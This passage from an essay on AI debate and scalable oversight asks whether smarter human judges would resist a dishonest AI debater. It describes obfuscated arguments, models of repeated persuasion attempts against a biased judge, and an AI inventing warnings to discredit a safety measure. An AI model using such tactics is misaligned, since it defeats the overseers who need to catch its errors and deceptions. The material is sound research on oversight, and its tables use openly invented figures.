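The study came closest to measuring judges' skill when it asked them, after the verdict, whether either side had seemed biased. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The manipulated side was right about half the time, so the judges who identified it were apparently not swayed. However, people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had noticed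 anything while reading.

Intelligence might help against some of these tactics. Mandel and colleagues, for example, found that people of higher ability were less prone to anchoring. Liu and colleagues recorded their judges' education and debating experience but did not compare judges on either in their main results. None of these debate experiments reports a test of judges' intelligence among its main results, so the case for cleverer judges depends on evidence from other tasks.

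Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth could shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, because GPT-5 gained less from having the truth on its side than human advisers did. But the advisers in their study had no opponent. In a debate, a more persuasive system would also be better at explaining what was wrong with an opponent's lie.

### Obfuscated arguments

Better explanations help only if the honest debater can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate questions, mostly tricky physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard, and sometimes impossible, for the honest debater to find. They called these obfuscated arguments and said they had no fix for them.

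Suppose Alice presents a 100-step proof of a false conclusion, and only one step is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If the judge asks him to name it and he guesses, he will be wrong 99 times in 100, and Alice can then honestly defend the step he picked. If he admits that he doesn't know, he sounds just like a dishonest debater trying to cast doubt on a sound proof.

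In mathematics, Bob can know that a proof is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If Alice claims that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. The splitting method that caught her when she miscounted the primes no longer works, because Bob doesn't know which half to challenge.

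Showing the judge everything may not be possible either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short enough for an AI system to check but too long for even the system to write out in a form that a person could check. The debaters therefore have to choose which parts the judge sees.

In this kind of debate, Alice is caught only if Bob picks out the bad step and the judge then recognizes the flaw:

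P(caught) = P(Bob finds the step) × P(judge recognizes the flaw)

The next table uses invented figures to compare a visible fallacy, which Bob nearly always finds, with a hidden flaw, where he has to guess.

| Flaw | Ordinary judge | Cleverer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fallacy | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 |
| Hidden flaw | 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006 | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 |

A cleverer judge catches many more visible fallacies, but almost no hidden flaws. Bob is as capable as Alice and has already failed to find the bad step, so a person only somewhat cleverer than today's overseers is unlikely to find it.

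A judge could also distrust long proofs in general. If each of 100 steps seems 99% certain, and the doubts about different steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37% (0.99^100). But a sound proof whose steps look equally certain would get the same 37%, so rejecting long proofs would make her more cautious but no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. A clever judge might do better to ask Bob how he knows the conclusion is false, in case he has a short argument of his own. If his argument is just as long and hard to check, though, she has two proofs she can't assess.

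It is unclear how often this problem would arise in practice. Michael and colleagues did not find it significant in their debates, where a few quotations from a short story could usually settle the question, but they thought it might appear with harder questions. According to work presented by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the problem is serious in theory because the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, while the honest debater may face a much harder task in answering it. Researchers have since proposed prover-estimator debate, which is designed to avoid the problem. They have proved some mathematical results about it, but those don't settle whether it would work with real AI systems and human judges.

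## What raising overseers' intelligence could change

If an AI debater can't find the flaw in its opponent's proof, a somewhat smarter human judge probably can't either. But overseers also miss many flaws that a person could find, and some people think the best remedy is to make humans more intelligent, for instance through genetic methods or brain implants. How much this would help depends on which kinds of mistakes it would prevent.

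### What advocates expect

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares call for shutting down the AI companies first, after which researchers with enhanced intelligence would have years or decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. They reject having an AI system find the solution because nobody could check whether its proposal was safe.

They hope that enhanced people would judge their own ideas better, still making plenty of mistakes but no longer being systematically overconfident on unfamiliar problems. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. But Einstein also spent his last decades on a unified field theory that never worked. His case shows that a very able person can find the right theory from little evidence, but not that such people know when they are right.

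tsvibt argues that more intelligence should also improve wisdom and judgement, because they are themselves difficult cognitive tasks. He is replying to critics of enhancement, who often say that humanity lacks wisdom, not cleverness. He also applies the reversal test: hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the best. He admits that this isn't a proof. It is a fair reason to expect some benefit, but it can't show how much.

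Some researchers who would rather improve AI systems than people agree that human judgement is a weak point. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and people make consistent mistakes when judging it. If developers train the agents to win human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

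One hard task for overseers is combining evidence. Suppose three experiments each suggest a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 times, but if they depend on the same doubtful assumption, all three could be wrong as often as once in ten. A more intelligent overseer might notice the assumption, unless she makes it too.

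### What sceptics expect

The fullest list of objections comes from tsvibt himself, who sets out in *HIA and X-risk part 2* every reason he can think of why enhancement might increase the danger from AI. He doesn't believe many of them as stated, although some give him pause. One objection is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control.

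Other objections concern oversight more directly. People who are used to being the cleverest in the room may become overconfident and stop listening to correction. The first enhanced people might also form a close community, share the same blind spots and check one another less, so that several reviewers would provide little more protection than one. Everyone else might also trust them too much.

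One commenter on the essay argues that intelligence does little for strategic judgement, because hardly any of the world's most intelligent people are working on the risk from AI. The argument works only if the commenter is right about the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could cite the same fact as evidence that intelligent people judge such matters well. Intelligent people may also agree that the danger is real and still prefer to work on something else.

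These objections don't rest on experiments with people whose intelligence was enhanced, because there have been none. The strongest sceptical prediction, that more intelligent people would rationalize more, also goes beyond the evidence on myside bias. In that research, more intelligent people were mostly about as biased as others, though even that much bias could be a serious problem in overseers.

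### Many tries at the same judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, distinguishes a judge's random errors, which vary from one occasion to the next, from systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of question. The difference matters a lot when a persuader can try many arguments and use whichever works.

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that every argument has a true merit, positive if it is sound and negative if it isn't. A debater is defending a false claim, and all its arguments have a merit of −3. To the judge, each one appears to have this merit:

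apparent merit = −3 + b + random error

Here b is a bias in favour of the claim, which the judge shares with other people. The random error follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The judge accepts any argument that appears to be above zero. The chance that a single argument succeeds is therefore

p = 1 − Φ((3 − b) / s)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the debater makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

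With s = 1 and no bias, p is about 1 in 740, so the debater needs about 510 attempts for an even chance of success. The next table gives the number for other cases.

| Bias towards the false claim (b) | Ordinary judge (s = 1) | Judge with half the random error (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 510 | 700 million |
| 1 | 30 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If higher intelligence halves a judge's random error and she has no bias, she becomes almost impossible to fool. With a bias of 2, the same improvement raises the number of attempts needed to fool her only from 4 to 30, and a model trained on human ratings may produce many thousands of answers during training. With a bias above 3, reducing random error makes the judge easier to fool. At a bias of 4, the ordinary judge accepts the first argument 84% of the time and the more precise judge accepts it 98% of the time, because her random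 error is less likely to offset the bias.

An easier way to halve random error is to average the scores of four ordinary judges whose errors are independent, though this can't remove a bias that all of them share. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell make a similar point about majority votes, which can strengthen weakly good judgement but also make weakly bad judgement worse. The majority of eleven independent judges is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

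Raising overseers' intelligence offers more than a larger panel would only if it reduces the errors they share. It may well reduce those that come from a lack of understanding. Four people who can't follow a piece of mathematics may all be impressed by the same bad proof, and one person who can follow it is more useful than all four. Greater intelligence is less likely to reduce errors that come from loyalty or from wanting a project to succeed.

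### Where the model goes wrong

The figure of 700 million assumes that errors follow a bell curve, whose thin tails make very large errors extremely rare. Real judges also have lapses. Suppose that once in every 1,000 arguments, a judge is so distracted that she accepts whatever she reads. The ordinary judge, without bias, then holds out for about 290 attempts and the more precise one for about 690, so halving random error little more than doubles the number of attempts they withstand. If enhancement made people better at arithmetic but no less prone to lapses, most of its apparent benefit would disappear.

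The attempts may also not be independent. A judge who has seen why one argument for a claim fails will probably reject similar ones. If half of the variance in the judge's error is shared by every argument for the claim, an unbiased ordinary judge withstands tens of thousands of attempts instead of 510. But when the shared error favours the claim, she is likely to accept one argument after another.

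An honest opponent would also help. Suppose the opponent exposes nine in ten of the false arguments that would otherwise succeed. With a bias of 2, the number of attempts needed rises from 4 to about 43 for the ordinary judge, and from 30 to about 300 for the more precise one. In this example, the opponent helps the ordinary judge slightly more than halving her random error does, and doing both helps more than either alone. Obfuscated arguments would remove much of this benefit, because the opponent couldn't say where the error was.

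A debater can choose which questions the judge has to answer. The AISI post points out that judges might be wrong about only a small share of the questions people normally ask, yet trained debaters could steer most debates towards those questions. A judge who scored 99% on an ordinary test might then be wrong most of the time. The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, the claim could then win only if the case for it did not depend on any such small set of answers.

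When a reader asked how to estimate a judge's error rate without knowing the right answers, the reply was that larger, more expert teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. A few enhanced people might help by checking a sample of ordinary judges' verdicts and estimating how often, and on what subjects, the judges are wrong. Researchers could also measure the judges themselves this way. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using signal detection theory to model judges in debates.

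### Beyond the range of the evidence

Advocates want people whose intelligence is far above the range psychologists have studied. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes hypothetical gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, or about two to three standard deviations. The goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to have many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Probably nobody has ever been that intelligent, and no existing test could confirm it if somebody were.

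If the link Sultan and colleagues found between cognitive reflection and judging headlines correctly continued in a straight line, someone seven standard deviations above average in cognitive reflection would judge about 95% of headlines correctly, compared with 68% for the average person. This assumes equal numbers of true and false headlines and no bias toward either answer. Even that person would get about one in twenty wrong on a fairly easy task. The real relation could flatten out well before that point, or it could steepen if only people above a certain level can see some errors.

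Irving and Askell suggest that debate may work only if judges meet a minimum standard. If many people are just below it, a modest increase in intelligence could make debate work where it had failed. But they warn that the minimum may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

Nearly all the evidence is also observational. Nobody has raised people's intelligence and then tested whether they became harder to mislead. People with high scores today have usually had more schooling, read more and spent years among others who argue with them. An adult with a brain implant would gain intelligence without this history. A child with enhanced genes might acquire much of this experience while growing up, but would take a couple of decades to become an overseer.

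The evidence also may not carry over to advanced AI, because the people who wrote the false headlines and ran the investment frauds were probably no more intelligent than many of their targets. Overseers would face a system that may be cleverer than they are and that continues to improve. In the model, if the debater learned to build false arguments with a true merit of −1.5 instead of −3, an unbiased judge with half the usual random error would again hold out for only 510 attempts. One generation of better AI systems could therefore cancel the gain from a very expensive improvement in overseers.

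This last problem is less serious for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop AI development before enhanced people begin their work. In their plan, the main danger is self-deception rather than a cleverer opponent. A company that kept improving its AI systems while waiting for better overseers could not rely on the same argument.

### Whether other qualities would rise too

An enhanced overseer would be much more useful if she also became more willing to look for evidence against her own view, but existing correlations suggest that this willingness would increase only slightly. Intelligence is weakly correlated with need for cognition. Even if that correlation arose entirely because intelligence increases need for cognition, a gain of 50 IQ points would reduce a misleading adviser's success by only about 3 percentage points through this trait, based on figures from Jones and colleagues. Open-mindedness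 might rise more, but the usual questionnaire would not reliably measure the change.

According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, AI safety research depends heavily on humility, patience and the ability to find flaws in one's own reasoning, which correlate less strongly with IQ than technical skill does. The essay also notes that traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase, so any method of enhancement is likely to target IQ, for which good tests exist. One commenter wants an equivalent test of wisdom but thinks wisdom may be easier to teach than other forms of intelligence.

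Research on forecasting offers some support for this. Irving and Askell cite Philip Tetlock's work on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Their success owed a good deal to habits of thought that improved with practice, and they did better still in teams. Even a brief course in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges" for debate in the same way. Unlike forecasters, however, overseers of advanced AI often won't find out later whether they were right.

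Irving and Askell also describe an informal debate in which a layperson misunderstood the question and so believed a computer scientist who was lying. In their next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar. Two debates are very little evidence, but the change was easy to make and didn't require a more intelligent judge.

### Refusing to be persuaded

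People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject can decide not to act on arguments about it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls this *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously right. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other eccentric historians, who contradicted one another but were nearly as convincing. He now accepts what professional archaeologists say about the ancient world, however good the case against them sounds.

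Alexander defends this policy with Bayes' rule. An argument's persuasiveness is evidence for a claim only if true claims are more likely than false ones to have persuasive arguments. We can add this to the search model to work out when an overseer should listen. Suppose she gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a debater can always find a convincing argument for a true claim. The table shows the probability she should give the claim after the debater presents an argument she finds convincing. It assumes that she knows her own bias and how many arguments the debater privately tested.

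| Arguments tested | Ordinary judge, no bias | Half the random error, no bias | Half the random error, bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 14% |
| 510 | 18% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The ordinary judge learns nothing from being convinced by a debater who has tested 5,000 arguments, so she should follow Alexander's policy and ignore the argument. If enhancement gave her the precision in the middle column, she could safely listen again. The biased judge in the last column should still ignore the argument, but she may find that harder to accept because she can follow it better.

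Alexander suspects that clever people are bad at this kind of refusal. Less educated people learn from experience that a smooth talker can argue them into anything, while a clever engineer may never have lost money or dignity to an argument he couldn't answer. This is speculation, but if Alexander is right, an enhanced overseer who has won nearly every argument with other humans may not be ready for an AI system that argues better than she does. Before starting work, enhanced overseers could practise on false arguments built to fool them and then see the correct answers, since feedback protected people from a bad adviser in experiments by Jones and colleagues.

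An overseer could also apply the policy partially by demanding more from every argument. In the model, an ordinary judge with a bias of 2 could accept only arguments whose merit appears to be above 2, instead of above 0. The debater would then need 510 attempts instead of 4. But the judge would be no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and on a subject where she had no bias, she would accept a sound argument with a true merit of 1 only 16% of the time instead of 84%.

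The value of this trade depends on what happens when the overseer says no. Irving and Askell think inaction is usually a safe fallback, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system. This works well for an overseer deciding whether to release a new system. If the system is already running, though, doing nothing means leaving it on. An overseer who ignores every argument she can't check would also ignore a correct but complicated warning that the system is dangerous. She could set a lower standard for warnings than for reassurances, but an AI system could exploit that by inventing warnings to stop a rival project or discredit a safety measure.

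The policy also gives up much of what people want from advanced AI, because an overseer who never acts on long arguments for strange conclusions will never use a solution that needs one. Alexander thinks doctors are right to wait for repeated studies before they believe an exciting result, and this lets medicine adopt strange ideas eventually. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety can rely on waiting in the same way, because the test that shows an argument was wrong may be the release of a dangerous system.
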